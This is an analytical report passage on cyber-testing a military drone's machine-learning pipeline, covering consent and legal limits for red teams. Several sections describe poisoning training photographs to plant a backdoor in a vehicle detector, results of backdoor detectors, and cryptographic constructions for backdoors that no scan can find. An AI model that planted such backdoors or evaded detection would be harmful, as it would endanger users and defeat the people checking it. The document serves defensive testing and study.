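The legal effect of those limits is partly unsettled. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search had not exceeded his authorized access. The Court left open whether contracts and policies can set the limits of access, or only technical barriers can. Suppose the maker gives a tester an account that can open every folder in Millrace, with a written order to stay out of the payroll folder. Opening that folder would breach the agreement, but it is less clear whether it would violate the Act.

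Subsection 1030(f) of the Act, as printed in Cyber Policy Portal's *Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency. An Army test command is neither, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it.

An NSA red team has a better argument, because NSA is an intelligence agency and a security test could count as protective. But the activity must already be lawfully authorized, so NSA would need separate authority to enter the company's network. The red team instruction provides that authority only for the Department's networks.

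Official summaries leave it unclear whether the exception covers weapons tests. An archived manual from the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section repeats that the Act excludes lawfully authorized law enforcement and intelligence activities, while Doyle's summary mentions only law enforcement. No court appears to have decided the question. A programme office would be unwise to rely on the exception when it could ask for consent.

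People can also disagree about consent afterwards. Suppose Dunlin's maker ran a bug bounty, a scheme that invites outsiders to report flaws, and a security company used a flaw it found to read the maker's staff records. The company might say the scheme allowed this, while the maker might say it covered only the public website.

The Department of War manual lists bug bounties as a type of test, so a programme could well face this problem. The rules would need to specify which systems researchers may attack, what they may do after getting in, and when they must stop.

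### Who tests a contractor's software factory

Under the manual, the government does penetration testing on the software factories it owns, and the developer tests those that a contractor owns. The tests cover people and processes as well as software, so they might include trying to trick an engineer into revealing a password.

Millrace counts as a contractor system. An Army official has authorized it, but the maker runs it on rented computers, and the authorization doesn't make it government property. The maker would therefore test both Millrace and Stockroom.

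If the maker runs the tests, it might be too lenient. The manual calls for qualified testers who are independent of the developers, and the government must at least observe all of the contractor's cyber tests. An observer can see which attacks the testers try, but might not realize that the plan omits the maker's weakest server. The working group could check for such omissions by comparing the plan with the group's own attack surface diagram.

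The division by ownership seems to be a default, not a ban. It appears in a column of "test considerations", and the manual also has the working group and the contracting officer write much closer government involvement into contracts. The provisions include:

- physical access to the contractor's facilities, to supplier and development environments, and to cloud infrastructure and the hardware beneath it
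- access to the contractor's test laboratories and to digital twins, which are simulated copies of a system
- the contractor's help in analysing the attack surface and planning government tests
- support for government-led cyber tests in facilities that the contractor owns and runs, with similar terms where it has outsourced the work
- where applicable, source code or the right to reverse-engineer the software

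Physical access would let a tester inspect Millrace's servers but not attack them. The provision on government-led tests comes closest to permitting an attack, but it is ambiguous because a test held in a contractor's laboratory may target the weapon and not the contractor's own network. In May 2025, for example, testers held a cyber event on new F-22A fighter software at a laboratory in St. Louis, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

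Dunlin's contract should therefore name Millrace and Stockroom as targets and specify which methods the testers may use. It should also state who pays if a test ruins a training run. The Army has the most bargaining power before it signs, and the maker could charge heavily for adding these terms later.

### Strike and do-not-strike lists

Before a government test begins, a readiness review has to examine the rules of engagement between the system's owner and the test team. These include an approved list of targets that the team may strike and another of those it must not. The manual prescribes no format. For a test of Dunlin's training and storage computers, the lists might look like this:

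| The team may strike | The team must not strike |
|---|---|
| Work accounts of two engineers who have agreed to take part | Any engineer's personal email or phone |
| A copy of the training code | The code for the next flight version |
| A practice dataset of 5,000 pictures | The dataset for the next flight version |
| A spare registry with its own approval labels | Stockroom's "approved for flight" label |
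| The maker's rented computers, by account number | The cloud company's own systems and its other customers |

The second column needs particular care with a learned model. If a tester's mislabelled pictures get into the real training set, they could affect every later version of the model until somebody finds and removes them, whereas a harmless file left on a server can simply be deleted. A practice dataset avoids this problem, but it must use the same accounts and permissions as the real one, or testers will learn little about who could alter the real pictures.

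Cloud providers also reassign addresses, so one that belongs to Millrace on Monday might belong to another customer by Friday. It is safer to identify targets by account and check them on the day of the test.

Some targets will be on neither list. For example, the testers might find a password in Millrace that also opens Oxbow's platform. An enemy would use it, but the testers should record it and stop, because the maker can't consent for Oxbow and the manual requires them to confirm permission for any network outside the system under test. If the team uses AI agents, it should also use technical controls to block forbidden addresses, since an agent could try the password before anyone could intervene.

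Under the manual, the test plan also defines how freely the team may move within the system under test, subject to safety and legal limits. An owner who wants an easy test could ask for a long do-not-strike list. The working group can't always refuse, but it can record each excluded target as untested so that nobody later mistakes a lack of findings for evidence of security.

### Commercial clouds

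In a rented cloud, the cloud company is responsible for protecting its buildings, its hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer protects its own accounts, settings, programs and data. Dunlin's maker can therefore let testers attack its Millrace accounts, but only the cloud company can let them attack the underlying computers.

Even the maker's consent is subject to the cloud company's rules. Large providers typically let customers test their own accounts but forbid attacks that overload the service or touch other customers' systems. If a tester in Millrace found a way through the software that separates customers, going any further might expose a hospital's patient records, and the cloud company probably couldn't consent to that on the hospital's behalf.

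The standard defence contract clauses don't clearly permit red-team attacks. According to a legal article on Mondaq, clause 252.204-7012 requires a contractor to report cyber incidents, and any outside cloud where it keeps protected defence information must meet a FedRAMP security baseline. Neither requirement gives the government permission to attack. Clause 252.239-7010, which applies when the Department buys cloud services, provides access for audits, inspections and similar activities to facilities that hold government data. It is debatable whether a red team's attack counts as a similar activity.

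The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* sets a stronger requirement. All contracts for cloud services made by the Department's organizations must include independent testing by an accredited red team, based on realistic threats. But the Army has no contract with Millrace's cloud company, because the maker rents the computers. The requirement might therefore not apply unless the Army put an equivalent term in the maker's contract and the cloud company accepted it.

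Testers have struggled to get this access even where the Department is the customer. In fiscal 2020, DOT&E wanted realistic attacks on the commercial cloud behind a planned office-software service and said these would require agreements, according to MeriTalk. The Department still wasn't doing such tests on the commercial side of its clouds when Breaking Defense (2023) covered DOT&E's later findings. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 attributed this to current contracts, which didn't let the Department independently assess vendor-owned infrastructure. DOT&E was planning assessments with Amazon Web Services at the time.

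Congress addressed part of this in section 1553 of the fiscal 2023 defence authorization act, which requires a policy and plan for testing commercial clouds that hold, or will hold, the Department's classified data (GovWin IQ, *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*). The requirements vary with the sensitivity of the data (Crowell & Moring, *FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*).

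The section also requires contract clauses that let the Department enter and test those systems. Alex Rossino of the research firm Deltek expected the Department to have to review dozens or even hundreds of existing contracts (Nextgov/FCW, *NDAA’s cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty DOD compliance lift, analyst says*, 2023).

The new law didn't bring access quickly. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 notes that recent legislation and the Department's main warfighting cloud contracts both required realistic red team assessments, but that limited access to proprietary infrastructure had prevented independent ones. DOT&E also lists among its reports a July 2023 memorandum on critical vulnerabilities associated with commercial cloud access.

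Testers have made some progress with zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request, including those from inside it. They completed two assessments of one cloud company's zero trust environment in fiscal 2023. Inside Defense reported a plan for NSA red teams to attack cloud vendors' zero trust systems. According to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*, a July 2025 memorandum gave NSA staff a part in judging whether commercial clouds comply with the Department's zero trust rules. A compliance review may not involve any attack, however.

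It is unclear whether a government red team has since attacked a provider's underlying infrastructure, or whether the Department has published the section 1553 policy. The policy wouldn't cover Millrace, because Millrace holds no classified data, but it could cover the Army's classified training network if that network ran in a commercial cloud.

### Whose consent each part of Dunlin needs

| Part | Who has to agree | Main difficulty |
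|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ground station | The programme office and Dunlin's authorizing official | Flight safety |
| Towline, on the Army network | That network's authorizing official as well | Other units' traffic |
| Overlook | The Army office that runs it and its authorizing official | Other programmes train on the same footage |
| Cross-domain solution | The officials responsible for it and for both networks | Classified data, and other users |
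| Test pictures and scoring software | The Army test office | Leaks could spoil later tests |
| Millrace accounts | The maker, within the cloud company's rules | Damage to a real training run |
| Computers beneath Millrace | The cloud company | Other customers' data |
| Stockroom | The maker | Live drones depend on its approvals |
| Oxbow's platform | Oxbow, and any company that hosts it | No direct contract with the Army |
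| Starting model's website | The site's operator, and the publisher for its own account | No contract at all |
| RoadPix | The volunteers who run it, and their hosting company | Strangers use the pictures |

Attacks on the government-owned parts are the easiest to arrange. Testing Overlook has a precedent, because in fiscal 2023 DOT&E's advanced cyber team supported assessments of large shared data stores, including Advana.

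Even when an attack is permitted, a suitable team may not be available. DOT&E reported the same year that the Department's red teams had lost many of their experienced operators. DOT&E was still developing ways to attack AI systems and was arranging to get models from the Department's AI office for red teams to practise on.

Permission to attack Oxbow's systems is harder to get, because the Army can reach Oxbow only through the maker's contract. The manual's provision for outsourced work supports asking for Oxbow's consent in that contract. But Oxbow may also label pictures for other customers, whose contracts could forbid it to give outsiders access to their data. A separate platform for the Army's work would make it much easier for Oxbow to consent, though testers would learn less about the platform that other customers use.

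Suppose Oxbow also hired labellers abroad, who used their own home computers to draw boxes on RoadPix photographs. Oxbow could let testers attack the accounts it provides, but each labeller would have to agree to attacks on their own computer. Many countries also have their own computer misuse laws, and a US contract wouldn't necessarily protect an American tester from prosecution there. A foreign government might also object to the US military breaking into a computer on its territory, even with the owner's permission. Lawyers would need to review each country separately, which could take longer than one of Dunlin's three-month retraining cycles.

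A realistic attack on the whole pipeline, from a photograph on RoadPix to a mistake in flight, would need several of these consents. If RoadPix, Oxbow, the maker and the cloud company each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, there would be a 41% chance that all four agreed.

RoadPix's volunteers are the least likely to agree to a test, since they have no contract with the Army and nothing to gain. Testers can still look at the site as any visitor can and read its published rules on who may upload. They shouldn't post misleading photographs there even if the volunteers allow it, because people who never agreed to the test might download the photographs and train models on them.

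## How can testers assess the parts they may not attack?

RoadPix's volunteers haven't agreed to an attack, but testers can still find out what misleading photographs from the site would do to the Dunlin drone. They can use a white card, a test ruling that credits the attackers with a step they haven't performed, such as gaining initial access. Here the ruling might be that 300 misleading photographs are already in the maker's copy of RoadPix. The testers then put 300 such photographs into a practice dataset and follow what happens.

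### Granting a step

The Department of War manual calls for test reports to describe any use of white cards, including how the system behaved under supply chain white cards. The compromised-patch test in Standard's briefing works the same way.

Testers can use a white card to learn how much damage follows from a step, but not how likely an attacker is to achieve it. A card that gives them a model with a backdoor already in it grants too much, because they then skip the labellers, filters and engineers that might have stopped the poisoned photographs. It is better to grant only the step that the testers lack permission to perform.

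A second white card for Dunlin could assume that an attacker has already swapped the model. The testers would put a doctored model file in a spare registry, give it the "approved for flight" label and see whether the ground station rejects it. If the station accepts it, they would time how long the crew takes to notice and to restore the right version. The doctored model should miss only launchers, because a crew would quickly notice a model that labeled every vehicle a car.

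### Copying the pipeline

Testers need to put white-carded data somewhere other than the real training set. The natural place is a closed-loop range (presumably one with no connection to outside networks), where the manual requires neither an authority to operate nor a certified red team.

For Dunlin, the range would hold copies of the training program, the labelling platform, the registry, a ground station and the filters between networks. Testers could steal passwords, corrupt labels and ruin training runs, then wipe the range when they finish. They should sign the practice models with a key that no real drone accepts, in case one of the models gets out.

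A copy's main weakness is that it leaves out whatever its builders didn't know about. If an engineer left an old server running in Millrace with a default password, a copy built from the network diagram won't include it. The testers could ask the maker to export the actual machine settings and account lists instead of describing them. The manual also requires the programme to plan how it will check the accuracy of any simulation, and to verify problems found in simulation by testing the real system.

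Testers should train a replica of a vehicle detector on a full-sized dataset or try several sizes, because it is unclear whether a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned pictures or a fixed share of the data. Using only a smaller training set would save time but could give a misleading result.

### Watching, searching and reading

The maker's testers can attack the real Millrace while government staff observe. Under the manual, the cyber working group reviews the contractor's test plans beforehand, and the contract should call for test evidence that any fixes work. The group could also measure how thorough the contractor's testers are by having a trusted engineer plant ten harmless weaknesses and counting how many the testers find. If they find six, their true detection rate could be from about 26% to 88%, but finding only one or two would be a clear warning.

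Before any attack, the test team can do what the manual calls "compromise hunting", in which experts examine a system for malicious code, backdoors and signs of earlier intrusions. In Millrace they would read login records, compare the training program with its last reviewed version and recompute file hashes. An owner may agree to this more readily than to an attack. The search also protects later tests, because a supposedly clean model trained on compromised computers makes a poor baseline.

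This kind of search can miss some attacks. If Millrace keeps its logs for 90 days, they won't show a break-in from last year, though its effect may persist in the weights. They also won't show an attack through RoadPix, because the uploader never entered Millrace.

Provenance records cover RoadPix better. Suppose the testers pick 300 training pictures at random and trace every one to its source. By the 3/*n* rule for trials with no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the pictures are untraceable. But 1% of a million pictures is 10,000, far more than an attacker may need. The testers would learn more by tracing all 2,000 launcher pictures, and then the pictures of trucks that a labeller marked as launchers. A traceable picture can still be misleading.

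Testers don't need permission to attack anything in a tabletop exercise, so it can cover every part of the pipeline. It is good at exposing confusion over responsibility, for example when the maker and Oxbow each expect the other to report a strange batch of photographs. Its findings are opinions, though, so if an engineer says she would notice 300 strange photographs, the testers should put that many in the replica and see whether she does.

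### Examining only the finished model

A much simpler proposal is to examine the model file very carefully and leave the pipeline alone. The Army receives the file anyway and can test it without asking Oxbow, the cloud company or RoadPix. An attack on training can affect the drone only through that file.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence agencies, spent several years on this approach. Its TrojAI programme began in 2020 and focused on finished models because buyers often can't see how a supplier trained them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Research teams wrote detection programs, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen, some clean and some with backdoors.

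Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that makes the model give a particular wrong answer.

The programme's main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

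| Type of model | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | Weight analysis | 0.75 |
| Object detectors, two rounds | Trigger inversion | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Image classifiers, five rounds | Trigger inversion, best team in each | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Malware detectors, three rounds | Weight analysis | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Large language models | Trigger inversion | 1.00 |

These are good results, and the object-detector scores matter most for Dunlin. An AUC of 0.96 could describe a program that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Suppose one Dunlin version in 100 has a backdoor. If the program flags a version, the chance that it really has one is

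(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

If the program passes the version, the chance falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which is well worth a few hours of computing.

The calculation assumes that the program would do as well on an enemy's backdoor as it did in the competition, which is doubtful. Trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and always looking the same, but a canvas cover over a launcher is large and hangs differently every time. Detectors also tended to overfit the models the teams practised on, and many were sensitive to changes in how those models had been trained.

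Backdoors with less reliable triggers can also be harder to detect. Four teams' detectors scored perfectly on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When testers tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the worst result was close to guessing. Results were better in an earlier question-answering round, where the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. A trigger that works only some of the time can still be useful to an enemy with many launchers to hide.

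BAIT, a later detector, averaged 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods. It reconstructs the sentence that an attacker trained the model to produce. Dunlin's model produces boxes and vehicle names, so BAIT has nothing comparable to reconstruct.

Clean models also set off alarms, because a model can learn a bad shortcut from untampered data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. Such alarms still matter to a cyber tester, because if Dunlin misses launchers under canvas, the enemy can exploit that flaw whether or not somebody planted it.

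Engineers may not be able to remove a backdoor they find. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the proportion of the attack's success it removed by the proportion of normal performance it kept. The best method for image classifiers scored at least 0.94. For language models, the best score was 0.52, compared with 0.45 for NIST's own example program.

### Backdoors that no scan can find

Better detectors may fix some of these problems, but there is a theoretical limit to what they can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, given some standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find.

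The first construction works on any classifier. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature made with the trainer's secret key. A slight change to an input can carry the signature and switch the classifier's answer. If the signatures are secure, a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers has no feasible way to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, so adding more test images won't help. This guarantee doesn't cover a tester who opens the model file, where the added check might be visible.

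The second construction withstands a full inspection, but only for certain simple models. The trainer uses the correct program and the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. For any practical test *D* that inspects the finished model,

P(*D* flags a backdoored model) − P(*D* flags a clean model) ≈ 0

In TrojAI's terms, no practical detector could have an AUC noticeably above 0.5, even if the tester had the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training.

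The proof covers a method called random Fourier features, and a similar one covers neural networks with a single hidden layer. The first assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any practical computer. The second assumes that finding a hidden cluster in a random network is also too hard. Dunlin's detector has many layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether other popular training methods have the same weakness. Their attacker also makes tiny, exact changes to the input, whereas Dunlin's enemy would need a trigger that still works when filmed by a moving camera.

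The theorem rules out any general promise that a clean scan proves a model clean, though it doesn't show that Dunlin could contain an undetectable backdoor. It also gives testers a reason to check the pipeline's source of random numbers, which they would probably otherwise ignore. The Army could supply those numbers itself, but it would then need proof that the maker had used them. Alternatively, the Army could train the flight version on its own computers, which would keep out a saboteur in Millrace but wouldn't protect against bad photographs.

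A newer result offers more hope for assessing photographs and labels. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the training program can learn the trigger rule from those examples, an investigator with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor that worked for the attacker prevented reconstruction of its trigger rule.

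However, the investigator needs examples already sorted into those that set off the backdoor and those that don't. Dunlin's testers would have to know that canvas covers were the problem before they could collect such examples. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists, so it would help most after a failure in the field. It also doesn't cover attacks that edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers.

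I would scan every version of Dunlin's model and would not accept the scan as a substitute for testing the pipeline. A scan takes little effort and may catch a careless attacker. But a clean scan is weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't tampered with the model, and even after a correct alarm, the Army wouldn't know from the scan which account, contractor or photograph to deal with.

### The completed table

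The ratings below are illustrative. They use the 1-to-5 scales from the emergency-vehicle table and assume an enemy that is good at breaking into company networks, often uses decoys and has no known agents in the Army. The drone's radio and maintenance port would have their own ordinary rows.

| External entity | Access vector | First susceptible component | How long a change persists | Technical rating | Threat rating |
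|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadPix users | Photo upload | Training set in Millrace | Until the maker removes the pictures and retrains | 3: uploading is easy, but the effect is uncertain | 4: cheap and easy to deny |
| Overlook's users | Stolen Army account | Stored footage | In every copy, until someone withdraws the clip | 2: few accounts, on a classified network | 4: one intrusion reaches several programmes |
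| Oxbow | Labelling instructions | Training labels | Until someone labels the pictures again | 4: one edit misleads every labeller | 4: small firms are easier to enter |
| Starting model's publisher | Download | Computer that loads the file | As long as the maker builds on the model | 3: further training may weaken a backdoor | 3: the enemy may not know which model the maker chose |
| Millrace's users | Stolen engineer's account | Training program | In the weights, until a clean retraining | 4: control of training is powerful, but needs a login | 5: fits the enemy's main skill |
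| Senders of data to the classified network | Cross-domain solution | Classified training set | Until the Army traces and removes the files | 3: valid pictures pass, but only in approved shipments | 3: easier to corrupt the pictures earlier |
| Stockroom's users | Registry account or software flaw | Ground station | Until a sound version replaces the file | 4: known flaws, though signatures catch altered files | 5: fits the enemy's main skill |
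| Army test office staff | Test pictures and scoring code | Evaluation harness | Until someone rechecks the set | 2: few people have access | 3: useful mainly alongside a bad model |
| Towline's users | Update package | Ground station | Until the next valid update | 2: the drone checks signatures and version numbers | 4: the enemy can record and jam the link |
| Ground station maintainers | Station software | Drone's loading software | Until someone reinstalls the software | 2: needs physical access or a stolen update key | 3: one station serves several drones |
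| Enemy vehicles | Dunlin's camera | Frames for retraining | Through every retraining that keeps the frames | 3: needs no login, but selection may drop the frames | 5: the enemy already uses decoys |

The same entities need a second table for permission. It assumes that the Army test office works on an authorized network of its own.

| External entity | Boundary status | Who may test it | Best substitute or addition |
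|---|---|---|---|
| RoadPix users | Outside | Nobody, without the volunteers' and host's consent | White-carded photographs in a replica |
| Overlook's users | Inside another boundary | An accredited red team, with the owner's approval | Altered clips in a copy of the store |
| Oxbow | Outside | Oxbow, or the government if contracts allow | Practice batch with some false labels |
| Starting model's publisher | Outside | Nobody, without the publisher's and site's consent | White-carded starting model with a known backdoor |
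| Millrace's users | Inside another boundary | The maker, with government observers | Search for intruders, then a replica |
| Senders of data to the classified network | Inside another boundary | A government team, with approval from both networks | Harmless marked files |
| Stockroom's users | Outside | The maker, with government observers | White-carded swap in a spare registry |
| Army test office staff | Inside another boundary | A government team from outside the office | Deliberately bad models submitted for scoring |
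| Towline's users | Partly inside Dunlin's | A government team, with the network official's approval | Replayed packages on a spare link |
| Ground station maintainers | Inside Dunlin's | A government team | Direct attack on a spare station |
| Enemy vehicles | Outside | A government team, on its own range | Friendly trucks with decoy panels |

A low technical rating here shouldn't excuse anyone from testing. Towline gets a 2 because the drone is supposed to check signatures. If a test showed that it didn't, the rating would go up.

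### One poisoned image set

The RoadPix row shows how a white-carded test would work in practice. All of Dunlin's results here are invented.

Under the white card, testers assume only that 300 photographs of launchers under canvas covers have reached the maker's download folder. On the range, the maker's normal software filters the photographs, and labellers who don't know about the test label the rest. If the filter removes 30 and the labellers correctly identify 60 as launchers, the other 210 go into the training set labelled as trucks.

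The engineers then train three models with the 300 photographs in the download and three without them. They need several of each because results vary between training runs. They score all six on pictures that none of the models was trained on, including 200 of covered launchers.

| Average result | Models without the photographs | Models with them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicles named correctly | 95% | 95% |
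| Uncovered launchers named correctly | 92% | 91% |
| Covered launchers named correctly | 70% | 25% |

The poisoned models miss 75% of covered launchers. The clean models miss 30%, because canvas makes launchers hard to see, so the attack's effect is the difference, 45 percentage points. With 200 pictures, the true difference could be anywhere between roughly 36 and 54 points, and variation between training runs widens that range.

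The testers should next measure the effect on the mission by having analysts at a ground station watch the marked pictures during an exercise. If the analysts catch a third of the launchers that the model misses, the attack raises the share that nobody notices from 20% to 50%. The testers should also measure how long the maker takes to find the 210 photographs and train a clean replacement.

A real attack might have less effect. Reese and colleagues include results for an image classifier with 16 planted backdoors. Small added patches, such as a smiley face, worked 92% to 98% of the time, while ordinary objects in the scene, such as a fork or a chair, worked only 18% to 43%. A canvas cover is closer to an ordinary object, so the testers should repeat the experiment with 100 and 1,000 photographs and then fly the drone over real covers.

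A large effect in this test would justify a higher technical rating. The test wouldn't show how likely the enemy is to get 300 photographs into the maker's download, because testers used a white card to assume that step had succeeded.

### How to report what nobody tested

A hurried reader could easily take "testers found no weaknesses in RoadPix" to mean "RoadPix is safe", even if nobody had tested the site. The manual helps to prevent this by requiring reports to include limitations, constraints, departures from the plan and white cards. It also requires later test plans to include any components that testers missed or deferred. However, it doesn't prescribe a way to mark an individual part as untested.

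A simple remedy is to give every row of the attack surface table one of five labels:

- attacked directly
- attacked in a copy
- granted by white card
- reviewed on paper
- not examined

Only the first two can support a statement that testers looked for a way in and didn't find one, and the second supports it only for the copy. The report should keep the original risk ratings for the other three, because an owner's refusal to allow a test doesn't make a part safer.

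Each untested part also needs a reason, a consequence and a person who can do something about it. For RoadPix, the entry might read:

Testers did not attack the RoadPix site because its operators had not consented. Instead, they used a white card, which assumes that an attack step has succeeded, to place 300 misleading photographs in the maker's download from the site. Recognition of covered launchers then fell from 70% to 25%. The likelihood of such an upload is unknown. The programme manager must decide by 1 March whether the maker may keep using RoadPix.

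The summary page matters most because a busy official may read nothing else. If testers attacked four of the eleven entities directly, the summary should include that count beside the findings, since a single green, amber or red score for the whole pipeline would leave it out.

### Who would do the work

The poisoned-image test alone takes 24 days, more than a quarter of Dunlin's retraining cycle. The engineers have to train 12 models, three each with 0, 100, 300 and 1,000 photographs, and each model takes two days on one machine. A programme might manage one or two such tests for each version, so the working group has to choose them carefully or spread them over several versions.

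People with the right skills may be harder to find than computers. The manual tells programmes to plan for cyber test teams that are in "low-supply but high-demand". Standard's briefing lists about two dozen roles for a cyber working group, from intelligence specialists to maintainers, but no machine-learning specialist. The omission is understandable because the briefing's example system has no learned model, but a programme office that copied the list for Dunlin would have nobody to design the poisoned dataset.

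The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Department's main agency for high-risk research, is trying to fill that gap. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which started in 2025, is meant to produce a model AI red team that can attack autonomous ground and air vehicles with a mix of physical, cyber, electronic warfare and adversarial AI techniques. Such a team would suit Dunlin well. It is unclear whether SABER has published any results, so programmes can't yet plan around its tools.

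The Secretary's order of May 2025 cut the staff of the Director's office, which oversees operational testing, from 94 to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The office published its annual report in March 2026, but its current staffing is unclear. The cut doesn't directly affect developmental testing, which a different office oversees, and the military services' own test organizations carry out most operational tests. But it leaves fewer people outside the programme office to ask why seven of Dunlin's eleven entities have no direct test. The F-35's missed cyber tests show how quickly a loss of staff can leave planned tests undone.
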